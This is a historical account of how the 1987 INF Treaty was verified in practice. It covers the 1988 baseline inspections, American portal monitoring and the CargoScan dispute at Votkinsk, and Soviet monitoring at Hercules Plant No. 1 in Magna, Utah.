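A team could enter a country only through designated airports called points of entry. There were 11 at first, including Washington, San Francisco, Frankfurt and Moscow. Americans inspecting a Soviet site had to enter through Moscow or the eastern Siberian city of Ulan-Ude, whichever was closer to the site. They had to announce the point of entry in advance, so the Soviets knew before a team landed whether it would inspect the western or eastern part of the country.

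The inspectors' tools were simple. A photograph in a brochure from the On-Site Inspection Agency shows two inspectors with scales, measuring tapes, a rod, a camera and a first aid kit. The protocol also allowed radiation detectors. Each time a team arrived, escorts examined its equipment in the team's presence to make sure it could not be used for anything unconnected with the treaty, and they kept any item that failed until the team left the country. Equipment stored at the airport went into tamper-proof containers in a secure place that neither side could open alone.

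Escorts largely decided where the inspectors could travel. The host provided meals, lodging and transport, and had to let the team telephone its embassy during an inspection. At least two inspectors on each team had to speak the host's language. At the site, the team could split into groups of at least two people.

Inspectors could bring cameras but could not take pictures themselves. They had to ask an escort to take each picture with the inspectors' instant camera, which made two prints, one for each side. The host therefore controlled what was in the frame, and the inspectors left with a photograph that both sides had seen. Any question that the host's explanations and photographs did not settle went into the report.

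The team leader wrote the inspection report in English and Russian. It listed the site, the type of inspection, the number of treaty items the team had seen and any measurements. An inspector and an escort had to sign the measurements as they were taken. The host could add comments to the report. The team leader and one of the escorts then signed it, and each side kept a copy.

### The first inspection

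The first American inspection took place at Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in what is now Belarus. Marine Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley led the team, which included Lajoie, and Colonel Ivan Abrosimov led the Soviet escorts. The table compares the treaty's time limits for a baseline inspection with Harahan's account of this visit.

| Step | Time limit | Rechitsa, 1–2 July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of inspection | At least 16 hours before landing | Washington sent the message 16 hours ahead |
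| Landing | At the time given in the notice | Team reached Moscow on the morning of 1 July |
| Naming of the site | 4 to 48 hours after landing | Kelley named Rechitsa after the four-hour minimum |
| Arrival at the site | Within 9 hours of the time set for naming it | Soviet escorts took the team by plane and bus, within the limit |
| Briefing and safety instructions | Up to 1 hour | About an hour |
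| Inspection | Up to 24 hours, plus up to 8 if the escort agreed | Began at 4:01 a.m. on 2 July and took about 8 hours |
| Report and other paperwork | Report within 2 hours, everything within 4 | Kelley and Abrosimov signed two copies at the base |

The first message gave the inspectors' names, the point of entry, the arrival time and the time when the team leader would name the site, but not the site itself. The host had to acknowledge the message within an hour. For close-out and short-notice inspections, the leader had to name the site sooner, between 4 and 24 hours after landing.

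Within an hour of the time set for naming the site, the host had to stop all missiles, stages, launchers and support equipment from leaving it. The host therefore had about an hour when it knew the destination and could still legally move a missile. Removing any of these items later would violate the treaty, but the inspectors might still be hundreds of kilometers away. Until they arrived, the United States had to rely on satellites, other intelligence or Soviet honesty to know whether the host was complying.

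At the site, the inspectors could guard the exits, patrol the perimeter and check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a treaty item. They could also stand at the doors of a building while colleagues searched it, so that nobody could take a missile out.

At the briefing, the host gave the team the number of missiles, launchers and other treaty items at the site and a diagram showing where they were. The inspectors then compared this information with what they found. Kelley's team needed only a third of its 24 hours at Rechitsa, but some of the larger Soviet sites took much longer.

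Surprise mattered less in the baseline inspections than in later ones. The hosts knew that inspectors could visit every declared site by the end of August, and they had at least 30 days to prepare. The timetable still made it harder to hide a discrepancy by moving equipment at the last moment. Each side could run up to ten baseline teams at once, and a team that finished at one site could go straight to another without leaving the country.

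### What inspectors could look into

Inspectors had the right to search a whole site, but they could look inside a building, container or vehicle only if it was large enough to hold a treaty item. The Agreed Minute of May 1988, also in the U.S. State Department edition, lists the items that set the minimum size. At Soviet sites they were the first stage of the SS-12 (4.38 meters long), the stage of the SS-23 (4.56 meters long), the SSC-X-4 cruise missile and the launch stand of the SS-4. At American sites they were the second stage of the Pershing II and the BGM-109G cruise missile, which was 0.52 meters in diameter.

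What inspectors could do with an object depended on its size and on what the host said it was.

| Object | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| Declared missile, stage or launcher | Look at the outside and measure it |
| Container said to hold one missile | Measure the outside to confirm that it could not hold two |
| Container large enough for a missile but said not to hold one | Weigh it or look inside |
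| Container or building too small for any treaty item | Measure the outside |
| Launch canister said to hold a permitted missile, such as the SS-25 | Look at the outside, measure it and use radiation detectors |

The same principle applied to rooms. If the host could show that a doorway was too narrow for a missile, the inspectors had no right to search further, even if the room itself was big enough to hold one. For other enclosed spaces, the host could satisfy the inspectors by letting them look in from the entrance.

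The rule let the two sides settle most arguments with a tape measure. A host could keep filing cabinets, small electronic equipment and other sensitive items closed without explaining what was in them.

The rule also depended on the dimensions in the treaty being right. If a country had overstated the size of a missile stage, it could have hidden one in a container that inspectors would leave closed because it seemed too small. The two sides had therefore agreed in May to weigh and measure randomly chosen examples. Commander John Williams of the US Navy led the American team that did this at six Soviet elimination sites during the baseline period, and a Soviet team did the same with American equipment. According to Harahan, inspectors on both sides used these measurements as their standard after that.

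A sealed canister could still hide its contents. Baseline inspectors generally accepted the host's statement that it held a banned missile, because the treaty left the closer check until the host was about to destroy the missile.

### The inspections of summer 1988

The two governments found mistakes in the data before anyone inspected a site. On 21 May they exchanged a list of 12 corrections, seven of which concerned American missiles, equipment or sites. The United States corrected its count of intermediate-range missiles outside deployment areas from 260 to 266. It also corrected the numbers at several depots and some of the dimensions of its cruise missile. The Soviet Union corrected the coordinates of two factories and replaced Aralsk with Kapustin Yar as an elimination site.

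These were probably clerical errors. In the spring, two OSIA colonels had visited the American treaty sites to check the diagrams, which gave the Americans a chance to catch mistakes before Soviet inspectors did. Correcting the errors also made the inspections more useful, because a team that found six unexpected missiles would have had to treat them as a possible violation.

The inspectors checked updated figures that described each side's holdings on 1 June.

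| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 31 | 130 |
| Missiles | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers | 289 | 825 |
| All treaty items | 2,332 | 5,439 |

The Soviet missile total was 94 higher than in November 1987. The November totals did not include the 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles, and the other 14 were the net change across the remaining types. Production was legal until 1 June, so an increase was not in itself a violation.

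On 1 July, as Kelley's team arrived in Moscow, 72 Soviet inspectors landed at Travis Air Force Base in California. Twenty-two were going to the plant at Magna, and the other 50 formed five baseline teams. They first inspected sites in California, Arizona, Utah and Colorado that had stored, tested or built missiles and launchers or trained their crews. On 4 July other Soviet teams began inspecting American missile bases in West Germany.

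The Americans had far more sites to inspect. By 5 July they had ten teams in the field, and over the 60 days the Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude. So many of the agency's 120 staff were traveling or working at field offices that at times fewer than 15 were left in Washington. Lieutenant Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist, remembered that the Soviets were well prepared and made a special effort to show the inspectors everything. The teams grew tired as the weeks passed and spent much of their time waiting in airports and riding buses on hot, dusty roads.

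By 29 August American teams had carried out 114 inspections at 129 Soviet sites, including 79 missile bases, 19 storage sites, 12 repair sites and 8 elimination sites. These inspections covered every declared site except Votkinsk, where monitors had taken up their posts at the gate. Sixteen of the American inspections also confirmed that a site had closed. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections.

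Harahan gives no count of the discrepancies that inspectors found, so the accuracy of the declarations at each site is hard to judge. He reports that the two sides together observed and recorded 7,681 treaty items, 90 fewer than the 7,771 they had declared for 1 June. He does not explain the difference, but it does not necessarily mean that anything was missing. The Soviet Union began destroying missiles on 22 July, before inspectors had visited every site, and some equipment was probably moving between sites.

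The later record gives better evidence that the missile figures were accurate. By May 1991 each side had eliminated exactly as many missiles as it had declared in June 1988. Inspectors watched the destruction, so a country that had declared missiles it did not have would have had too few to destroy. The totals could not rule out extra missiles at an undeclared site. Lajoie recognized this limit in an interview soon after the baseline period ended, saying that inspectors could return with more confidence about compliance "at that particular site."

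## Monitoring the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant

The American inspectors who reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988 had to make sure that no SS-20 left a plant they could not enter. They could only watch the fence and the exits, day and night, and examine what came out, whereas a baseline team at a missile base could walk through the sheds and look inside anything large enough to hold a missile.

The plant had assembled three of the banned missiles, the SS-12, the SS-20 and the SS-23. The negotiators chose it because it was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. Lajoie explained that workers at Votkinsk assembled the missiles from rocket motors, canisters and other parts made at other factories. The finished missiles left by rail, each in a launch canister inside a special railcar. *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites*, an Air Force thesis (Trembley,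 1990), states that the SS-25's canister was large enough to hold an SS-20. An inspector who measured only the canister therefore could not tell which missile was in it.

### The compound and its residents

The American compound covered about two and a half acres and stood roughly 50 yards in front of the plant's main exit. A railway line and a road ran from this exit past the compound, and any vehicle that could carry an SS-20 had to leave this way. The Inspection Protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, allowed the plant no more than two other exits, and the Americans could put sensors at both. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency, and the plant had to tell the inspectors beforehand, so it could not fly a missile out without their knowledge.

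Colonel Douglas Englund of the US Army led the first team of 24, five of whom had arrived on 21 June to survey the site. They stayed at a hotel in the city, and Soviet escorts took them 15 kilometers by bus to the plant for each shift. On their first day they began patrolling the 4.7-kilometer perimeter and checking every road vehicle and railcar that left. Harahan describes round-the-clock shifts of a duty officer and three inspectors. American policy required inspectors always to work in pairs. Soviet escorts and interpreters were present whenever the inspectors measured anything.

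The treaty allowed up to 30 residents at the site. OSIA's own inspection teams did the work for the first six or seven weeks, until contractors from Hughes Technical Services Company arrived in mid-August. Hughes supplied up to 23 of the 30 residents, including civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. General Daniel, who led the planning task force, had recommended contractors partly because he had instructions to keep the new agency small. A few OSIA officers commanded the site and dealt with Soviet officials. For the first 16 months, Englund and Colonel George Connell of the Marine Corps alternated as commander every three or four weeks. Connell told the Boston Globe that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that it was up to the Soviets to prove him wrong.

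The specialists also served as inspectors. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, described the work in a letter that Harahan reprints. Every resident spent several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building full of equipment, watching the traffic leave the plant. Residents had to apply 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, and Soviet officials often refused. The protocol allowed them to travel up to 50 kilometers from the plant, with permission and only for leisure. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that relationships formed at the site between inspectors and their hosts still led to at least half a dozen marriages. Many of the Soviet interpreters were young women who had just graduated, and most of the American inspectors were men.

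The treaty made the United States pay for the food, housing and transport of the 30 people it kept at the gate. Trembley cites an OSIA estimate of about $12.4 million for the monitoring system, excluding research and testing. Installing and running the site from June 1988 to July 1989 cost more than $10 million on top of that. Trembley concluded that the Americans would have to import almost everything they used, because the Soviet economy could not reliably supply even ordinary food of the quality they expected. In January 1989 the US Air Force flew ten cargo flights to Izhevsk, the nearest large city, where the temperature was about minus 39 degrees Celsius. Soviet engineers built three dormitories and an office building in the compound, and the inspectors moved in around the beginning of April.

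### The sensors at the exits

The Americans had the right to install vehicle sensors, weight sensors, cameras and measuring equipment outside the plant's perimeter. They could also have their own power supply and devices for authenticating the data. The Soviet side was not allowed to interfere with the equipment or keep the inspectors away from it. Patrols on the perimeter used American radios to contact the data collection center, where the sensor signals arrived.

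The data collection center did not reach Votkinsk until January 1989, so in the first months the inspectors probably did most of the checking by eye and by hand. By June 1989 they had most of the system running. A vehicle leaving the plant crossed sensors in the ground that set off an alarm in the center. The inspectors on duty could see the vehicle on closed-circuit television and stop it with traffic lights and barriers. An infrared profiler then recorded the vehicle's outline and compared it with the dimensions of an SS-20. The road and the railway each had a profiler.

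The United States decided not to install scales for trucks or railcars, although the treaty allowed both. Harahan does not explain why. Scales would have helped the inspectors rule out large but light vehicles, but they would have done little to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25, because the two missiles had similar weights in their canisters. The Americans needed to see inside the canister, and the equipment for that was not yet ready.

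### How a railcar left the plant

Section IX of the Inspection Protocol set out what inspectors could do with each vehicle leaving through the main exit. The two governments had agreed in a May 1988 compromise that the relevant size at Votkinsk would be that of an SS-20 launch canister, about 19 meters long.

| Vehicle | What happened at the exit | When it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Too small or too light to hold an SS-20 | Inspectors could measure and weigh it from outside | At once |
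| Large and heavy enough, but the plant declared that it held no such missile | Inspectors looked inside or measured the interior | When they found no container or covered object large enough to be an SS-20 |
| The same, with a large container or covered object inside | The Soviet side had to show that the object was not an SS-20 or its longest stage | When it had done so |
| Declared to hold a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20 | Inspectors could measure and weigh the canister, image its contents and open a limited number of canisters | When they had confirmed that the missile was not an SS-20 |

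A railcar carrying an SS-25 fell into the last of these groups. Before the car reached the exit, the plant had to declare that there was a missile of that size inside. The inspectors stopped the car, measured it and went inside to measure the length and diameter of the canister. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, remembered shimmying along the canister. All the measuring equipment had to stay outside the canister. The Americans took the measurements, and a Soviet escort observed and certified them.

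The inspectors had the right to image the contents of every missile canister that left the plant, using equipment that did not damage the missile. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened. The railcar went into a building with a controlled environment, where Soviet workers removed the canister's front dome. The inspectors then measured the missile's stages while it stayed in the canister, to check that it was not an SS-20 and that no more than one of its stages looked like an SS-20 stage.

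The burden of proof depended on what the plant declared. If it declared that a large container held something other than a missile, Soviet officials had to prove this, and they could choose how. If it declared a missile, the inspectors could investigate with their own equipment. Declaring that a railcar held no missile would therefore have been a poor way to smuggle out an SS-20, because the inspectors could look inside and ask about anything of the right size. Hiding the SS-20 in an SS-25 canister and declaring it as an SS-25 would have been much more likely to work.

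The inspectors reported monthly instead of after each inspection. Within three days of the end of each month, the American team leader gave the Soviet escort a report listing the number of vehicles carrying declared missiles that had left, the measurements of the missiles' canisters, and the stage measurements from any canister the inspectors had opened.

### Measuring a stage inside a canister

An inspector who could see the whole missile could have identified it by counting the stages, since an SS-20 had only two. But only the front was visible when Soviet workers opened a canister. Lajoie said that it was difficult to see past the third stage to the second, which was the one that mattered. A cheater might have put a dummy third stage on an SS-20, or used the kind of sleeve that American officials worried about. While waiting for the imaging machine, the United States was negotiating with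 the Soviets over an optical-mechanical instrument that inspectors could push into an open canister to measure the second stage.

The second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 meters long and that of the SS-25 was 3.07 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The difference was 20 centimeters, or about 7 percent, slightly more than the six inches Lajoie had mentioned. To tell the stages apart by length alone, inspectors had to measure them through the walls of a railcar and a canister with an error of less than 10 centimeters, half the difference.

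The two governments later agreed on a general tolerance for measuring treaty items. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* allowed results less than 3 percent from the declared figure. If the same margin applied to both second stages, an SS-20 stage could measure up to 2.96 meters and an SS-25 stage as little as 2.98 meters, leaving a gap of only about two centimeters. The 3 percent rule was not written for SS-25s, so these figures are only a rough guide to how precise the image had to be.

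The Americans made the image with CargoScan, an X-ray system large enough for a railcar. It worked somewhat like an airport baggage scanner. A cable pulled the railcar between an X-ray source on one side of the track and a detector on the other, and the inspectors measured the length and diameter of the second stage on the image. The source was a linatron, a particle accelerator that produces X-rays powerful enough for industrial work. Lajoie expected it to show what was inside the railcar, the canister and even part of the missile, which would also reveal an SS-20 hidden in a sleeve.

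The inspectors needed only the dimensions of one stage, but an X-ray picture of a missile could show far more. The SS-25 was one of the Soviet Union's newest weapons, so Soviet officials had good reason to care what else the pictures might show, how the Americans made them and where they kept them.

### Opening eight canisters a year

Opening eight canisters a year could deter cheating even though most canisters stayed shut. The inspectors chose which canister to open after the railcar had left the plant, so Soviet workers had to load each missile without knowing whether the inspectors would look at it. If the inspectors found an SS-20, they would have evidence of a clear violation.

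How likely they were to find one depended on how many missiles left the plant and how many of them were illegal. If *N* missiles left in a year, of which *m* were hidden SS-20s, the chance of missing all of them with eight random openings was

(*N* − *m*)/*N* × (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *m* − 7)/(*N* − 7).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 missiles left in a year.

| Hidden SS-20s in the year | Chance that eight random openings would find at least one |
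|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent |
| 5 | 42 percent |
| 10 | 67 percent |
| 20 | 91 percent |

A country that wanted to smuggle out a single missile might accept a one-in-ten risk of discovery, but one missile would have been of little military use. A secret force large enough to matter would have required many shipments, and the risk grew with each one. Even at one hidden missile a year, with 80 missiles leaving the plant each year, the chance of discovery over 13 years would have been about 75 percent.

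These figures hold only if an inspector who opened the right canister would have recognized the SS-20, which was not certain before CargoScan because the view beyond the third stage was poor. The Americans also had to spread their openings unpredictably over the year. If they had used all eight by Christmas, Soviet officials would have known that no canister would be opened until the next year's allowance began. The inspectors therefore had to keep at least one opening in reserve for the threat to be credible. Once they could X-ray every missile, they would no longer depend on chance.

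### The Special Verification Commission

The treaty left many practical questions about the gate unanswered. One task of the Special Verification Commission, which began meeting in Geneva in June 1988, was to settle those that the people at Votkinsk could not. Besides settling disputes, the commission could agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness." Under the Inspection Protocol, such measures did not count as amendments to the treaty, which made it easier to change procedures without going back to the Senate.

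Englund and Connell met often with Anatoly Tomilov, who represented the plant and the Soviet Ministry of Defense Industry. They discussed construction schedules, equipment and whether the two countries' inspectors were being treated equally. Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the two American commanders often visited Magna to see for themselves. Problems the two sides could not solve at the gate went to their governments and then to the commission, where portal monitoring was one of the main subjects for the first 18 months.

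Ambassadors Steven Steiner and Mikhail Strel'tsov signed the resulting Memorandum of Agreement on 21 December 1989. It covered subjects including aircraft call signs, medical care and ways of destroying missiles, but according to Harahan, portal monitoring received the most attention. The memorandum set out the procedures for patrolling the perimeter, measuring missiles and installing CargoScan. Inspectors could open eight canisters a year, and the memorandum defined that year as the 12 months beginning on 1 June, the anniversary of the treaty's entry into force.

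The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the memorandum shows how much the Soviet side could learn about American equipment before anyone used it.

- At least ten days before a shipment arrived, the United States had to send a detailed inventory, including where it would install or use each major item.
- Soviet officials could examine the cargo at the airport or at the plant. Both sides then drew up and signed an inventory before the Americans could begin installing it.
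- The Americans had to hand over installation drawings and operating manuals and discuss them with Soviet officials before using them.
- Soviet officials could watch the installation, testing and operation of the equipment.
- If the equipment could do anything unconnected with inspecting for the treaty, the Americans had to stop using it and remove it from the country.

The last rule could cause difficulties for CargoScan. Measuring a stage with an X-ray machine was plainly what the treaty intended, but also recording details of the SS-25's design arguably was not. The treaty gave the Americans the right to image missiles, and the rules for documents called for discussion, but Harahan writes that Soviet officials also had to approve the equipment and its operating procedures before scanning could begin.

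The memorandum also confirmed that either side could still install agreed equipment after the treaty's deadline. The treaty required each side to ensure that the other could establish a permanent monitoring system within six months of entry into force, by 1 December 1988. CargoScan was more than a year late when the two ambassadors signed the memorandum.

### The dispute of March 1990

For most of the first two years, the work at Votkinsk went fairly smoothly. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported in June that Lajoie thought the Soviets were "holding up their end of the bargain." Secretary of State James Baker told Congress that the Soviets had quickly resolved a few anomalies. CargoScan was the main unfinished task. Soviet engineers had laid its foundations, built a railway spur and put up a shielding wall during the first year, and all the system's modules were in place by mid-November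 1989. In January 1990 the Americans installed the X-ray source, tested the system and declared it ready.

In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, how the two sides would operate the machine together, and whether the X-rays were safe. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson of the US Army, the site commander, answered each point and argued that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorized scanning, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

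On 1 March the plant declared that a railcar with a missile was about to leave. The inspectors measured it as usual, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviets refused to move the railcar into the CargoScan building. The two sides agreed to put it in the environmentally controlled building inside the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it constantly while officials in Washington and Moscow considered what to do. It stayed there for eight days.

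On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar would leave immediately and that more missiles would follow without scanning. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty right to image the missile. He had photographs taken and asked to open the canister, using one of the eight openings allowed that year. The Soviets agreed, and the railcar then left. Later that day two more missiles left unscanned, over American objections. Both were inspected manually, but the inspectors did not open their canisters.

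Baker protested to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. George Look, who represented the secretary of defense on the Special Verification Commission, led the American delegation, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defense industry led the Soviet one. They spent five days going through the procedures with Peterson, Connell and Tomilov. The experts agreed on technical and operational changes that satisfied the Soviet concerns and, according to Harahan, still let CargoScan do what the memorandum required. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles leaving the plant.

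### The inspector's account

Harahan relied on a report that Peterson wrote on 10 March and on the American government's later report to Congress about Soviet compliance. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (Lifflander, 2015) gives the view of an inspector who was there. The two accounts agree on the main dates, the canister opening and the settlement, but they explain the Soviet objections differently and differ in how serious they make the confrontation seem.

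Lifflander recalled that the Soviets worried about what the X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and what details of its design they might reveal. Harahan's list sounds more technical but probably describes the same concerns. Safety would include the fuel, and the storage of magnetic tapes mattered because the tapes could preserve information about the missile. Lifflander also describes pressures on both sides that the official history leaves out. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty were citing the delay in CargoScan as an example of why arms control could not be verified. Plant managers faced fines from the Defense Ministry for late delivery. They told the Americans, only half joking, that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked for help paying them.

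He also disputed a Washington Post report by the columnists Evans and Novak that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians. He wrote that two soldiers with rifles accompanied every missile railcar and never pointed their weapons at anyone. While the Americans and the guards watched the railcar together, the guards put their rifles on the floor and everyone threw a foam football around. Harahan calls the Soviet decision to move the railcar "an extremely serious action," which fairly describes the diplomatic dispute but conveys little of the mood in the building.

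Harahan and Lifflander differ slightly on the order of events on 9 March. In Harahan's account, the Soviets announced that the railcar would leave, and Peterson then asked for the canister to be opened. In Lifflander's, the canister was opened first, and the Soviets then demanded that the missile be allowed to leave unscanned, although he describes this as a renewed demand. Peterson's report, written the next day, is probably the better guide to the sequence. Lifflander is more useful on what the inspectors saw. They shone flashlights along the missile and made out three stages, which indicated that it was an SS-25. He called this the next best thing to a scan.

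The accounts also disagree about whether the refusal broke the treaty. Lifflander writes that the Americans declared it an "ambiguity" and not a violation. But Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes a 1993 administration report that lists the refusal to allow scanning for ten days among six Soviet violations of the treaty. Lifflander may have been remembering a label that officials used before the government reached its formal judgment. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought none of the six violations was militarily significant. He attributed them mostly to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements about procedure.

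His judgment seems right for the CargoScan dispute. The Soviets delayed a right the treaty clearly gave the Americans, and Baker had good reason to protest, because accepting the refusal could have made scanning optional. But only three missiles left unscanned during the confrontation, and the one the inspectors looked at appeared legal. They had checked the other two about as well as they had checked most missiles since 1988.

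### The months before scanning

From July 1988 until the dispute began in March 1990, the inspectors could not confirm the length of the second stage inside any canister that stayed closed. They knew how many declared missiles had left the plant and that each canister had the expected dimensions, but a canister of that size could hold either missile. They had to rely on the Soviet declaration of the contents and on the deterrent effect of opening some canisters. Under the memorandum's definition of a year, they could have opened no more than 16 canisters by the time scanning began, and even an open canister gave them a poor view of the second stage.

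The other parts of the system were more reliable during this period. Perimeter patrols and the limits on what could go through the gate made it hard for an SS-20 in its canister to leave by another exit. A railcar could not have carried one out as ordinary cargo without someone noticing a 19-meter object. The gap was that an SS-20 could have left inside an SS-25 canister. Harahan writes that the American government did not consider portal monitoring fully operational until it had CargoScan.

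The gap does not seem to have alarmed the administration much, since Baker told Congress in June 1989 that he was satisfied with Soviet compliance. A hidden SS-20 would have been of limited use without trained crews and a way to launch it, and the Soviet Union could no longer test-fly the missile to check that it worked. These constraints made cheating less likely but did not establish what had left the plant.

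CargoScan could not later determine whether an SS-20 had left in an SS-25 canister in 1989, because it could examine only missiles that were leaving the plant. American inspectors might have come across such a missile later at a converted SS-20 base, but they had no right to open the canister there.

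## Hosting Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah

When Soviet inspectors began monitoring Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna on 5 July 1988, the plant had not made a Pershing II rocket motor for a year. But it still made other rocket motors and was part of a larger complex that worked on some of America's newest long-range missiles, so the United States had to let the inspectors check for Pershing motors without letting them learn about the other work. Magna was the only American defense plant that Soviet inspectors ever monitored continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, which reproduces part of Harahan's history.

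### Why Hercules Plant No. 1

In return for access to Votkinsk, the United States had to open an "agreed" plant that had previously made INF missiles. Hercules made Pershing II motors at Plant No. 1 from 1982 to June 1987.

The Soviets accepted the American offer only on 24 November 1987, in the last minutes of that day's talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987). A senior American official told the newspaper that the Soviets "thought we were just bluffing." They had expected the United States to give up its demand for access to Votkinsk rather than let Soviet inspectors near an American plant.

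Harahan's history states in one passage that the United States designated the Magna plant "for reasons of reciprocity" and in another that the Soviet Union chose it. Both may be partly right, since the two governments had to agree on the site.

There is little sign that the Soviets suspected secret production at Magna. A senior Pentagon official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* that the Soviets "won't need to look for violations," because they could send a Soviet reporter to congressional hearings. He was exaggerating, but the United States debated its defense budget in public and would have found it hard to restart a missile program secretly.

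The Soviets also chose not to install an X-ray imaging system at Magna, although the treaty gave them the same right to one as the Americans had at Votkinsk. They had much less need for it, because their inspectors could look at and measure rocket motors directly, while the Americans had to inspect missiles sealed in canisters.

### Preparing a working plant

Hercules employed about 4,000 people at Magna, an industrial town of 22,000 about 15 miles west of Salt Lake City. Ted Olsen, a company spokesman, said in the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987) that 75 to 80 percent of the operation there was "missile oriented." Besides the Pershing II motors, Hercules had made motors for the land-based intercontinental MX and the submarine-launched Trident 2, which the treaty did not cover.

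The first task was to separate the old Pershing area from the rest of the complex. Hercules and OSIA arranged for a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, enclosing 185 acres. Any vehicle that could hold a Pershing II first stage had to leave by a single new road, which led past the Soviet inspection area. Smaller vehicles could use two other exits, which the inspectors also watched.

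The fence helped both sides by giving the inspectors a definite boundary to patrol and keeping most of the complex outside the area they were entitled to monitor. But Hercules was still making rocket motors inside the fence, and the inspectors could examine any motor above a certain size as it left.

Hercules seems to have had little say at first. On the day the negotiators agreed to open an American plant, Shultz refused to name it until officials had told the companies and members of Congress concerned. A week before the inspectors arrived, Lajoie praised Hercules for its "cooperation," which Harahan says came after "a difficult start," though he does not explain the difficulty. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a later review of the treaty by Congress's audit agency, raised the treatment of private companies as an issue for future agreements and said that contractors should have an opportunity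 to react to proposals affecting their property.

American law gave private companies some protection that a Soviet state factory did not have. Koplow argued in *Arms Control Inspection* that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, would allow many kinds of treaty inspection but rule out some and require a warrant for others. At Magna the inspectors stayed outside the plant and checked only what left it, which was probably easier to justify under the Constitution than searching the buildings would have been.

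Soviet officials visited early to plan their side of the work. One of the first was Vladimir Sadovnikov, head of the Votkinsk Production Association, who came to Utah in February 1988. American inspectors would soon be stationed outside his own plant, so he had good reason to be interested in how Hercules handled hosting Soviet ones. In April another Soviet delegation visited Magna and then went to Albuquerque, New Mexico, to see a full-scale model of the equipment the Americans wanted to use at Votkinsk.

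OSIA put Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski of the US Navy in charge at Magna, with a small staff of technical managers, contract specialists and security people. All the plant's employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on security precautions. The Americans gave the Soviets diagrams of the perimeter and photographs of the kinds of vehicles that would leave the plant, so that the inspectors would know what ordinary traffic looked like.

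### Checking the traffic

Colonel Anatoly Samarin led the first team of 22, which reached Utah on 2 July. He delayed the start of monitoring until 5 July out of respect for Independence Day. Samarin said his inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals. They observed every vehicle leaving the plant and patrolled the fence at random times, usually on foot.

Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant in an average week. Most needed only a visual check. The United States had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. The driver then took it to the inspection area, where the Soviets measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod to see whether it exceeded those dimensions. American escorts watched and confirmed the measurements.

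The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* described the simple Soviet equipment for measuring length, height and width, which consisted of three long, thin white sticks with black numbers. An American official compared them with the infrared profiler planned for Votkinsk and wondered which would work better at minus 40 degrees. The inspectors wore anti-static suits when they examined a rocket motor, presumably because a spark could ignite the fuel.

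In late July a Soviet aircraft delivered four prefabricated modules for a monitoring building and two small booths for the road exits. American officials inspected them at the airport before taking them to Magna. By mid-October the Soviet inspectors were watching traffic from the new building. They later also had traffic lights, gate switches and closed-circuit television.

The Memorandum of Agreement of December 1989 changed the length threshold from 3.68 to 3.25 meters. Harahan mentions the change in a footnote but gives no reason for it. The Soviets may have worried that a Pershing stage could leave without some of its parts, much as the Americans had worried that an SS-20 could leave Votkinsk without its front section.

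A load 3.4 meters long and 1.1 meters in diameter would have been too short to qualify for inspection under the old rule but long enough under the new one. The change could therefore only have increased the number of loads that qualified. Harahan does not say how many loads the Soviets inspected before or after the change, so the size of any increase is unknown. If the plant shipped few objects between 3.25 and 3.68 meters long, the change would have made little difference to the inspectors' work.

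### Escorts, travel and local people

Lajoie said that when 30 Soviets were at Magna, he had a similar number of Americans escorting them. He told reporters the escorts were there "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more." Customs officials also routinely searched the inspectors' luggage and equipment when they landed in Washington or San Francisco.

The Soviets at first had the same 50-kilometer travel limit as the Americans at Votkinsk. This worried Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, because other defense companies were within that distance. According to the Deseret News' *Work done*, the United States gradually relaxed the limit and eventually let the inspectors visit all of Utah's national parks and the places in between, with a government escort.

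Local people were curious about the inspectors and mostly friendly. In December 1987 the owners of a hardware store in Magna put up a sign telling customers to arm themselves with a bazooka, and handed out Bazooka bubble gum to anyone who asked. Some children in town feared the Soviets might plant bombs. But the Deseret News' *Utah Welcomes Soviet Inspectors* (1988) reported that 13 schoolchildren met the first team with a welcome banner when it landed in Salt Lake City, and had prepared 1,000 folded paper cranes as a gift.

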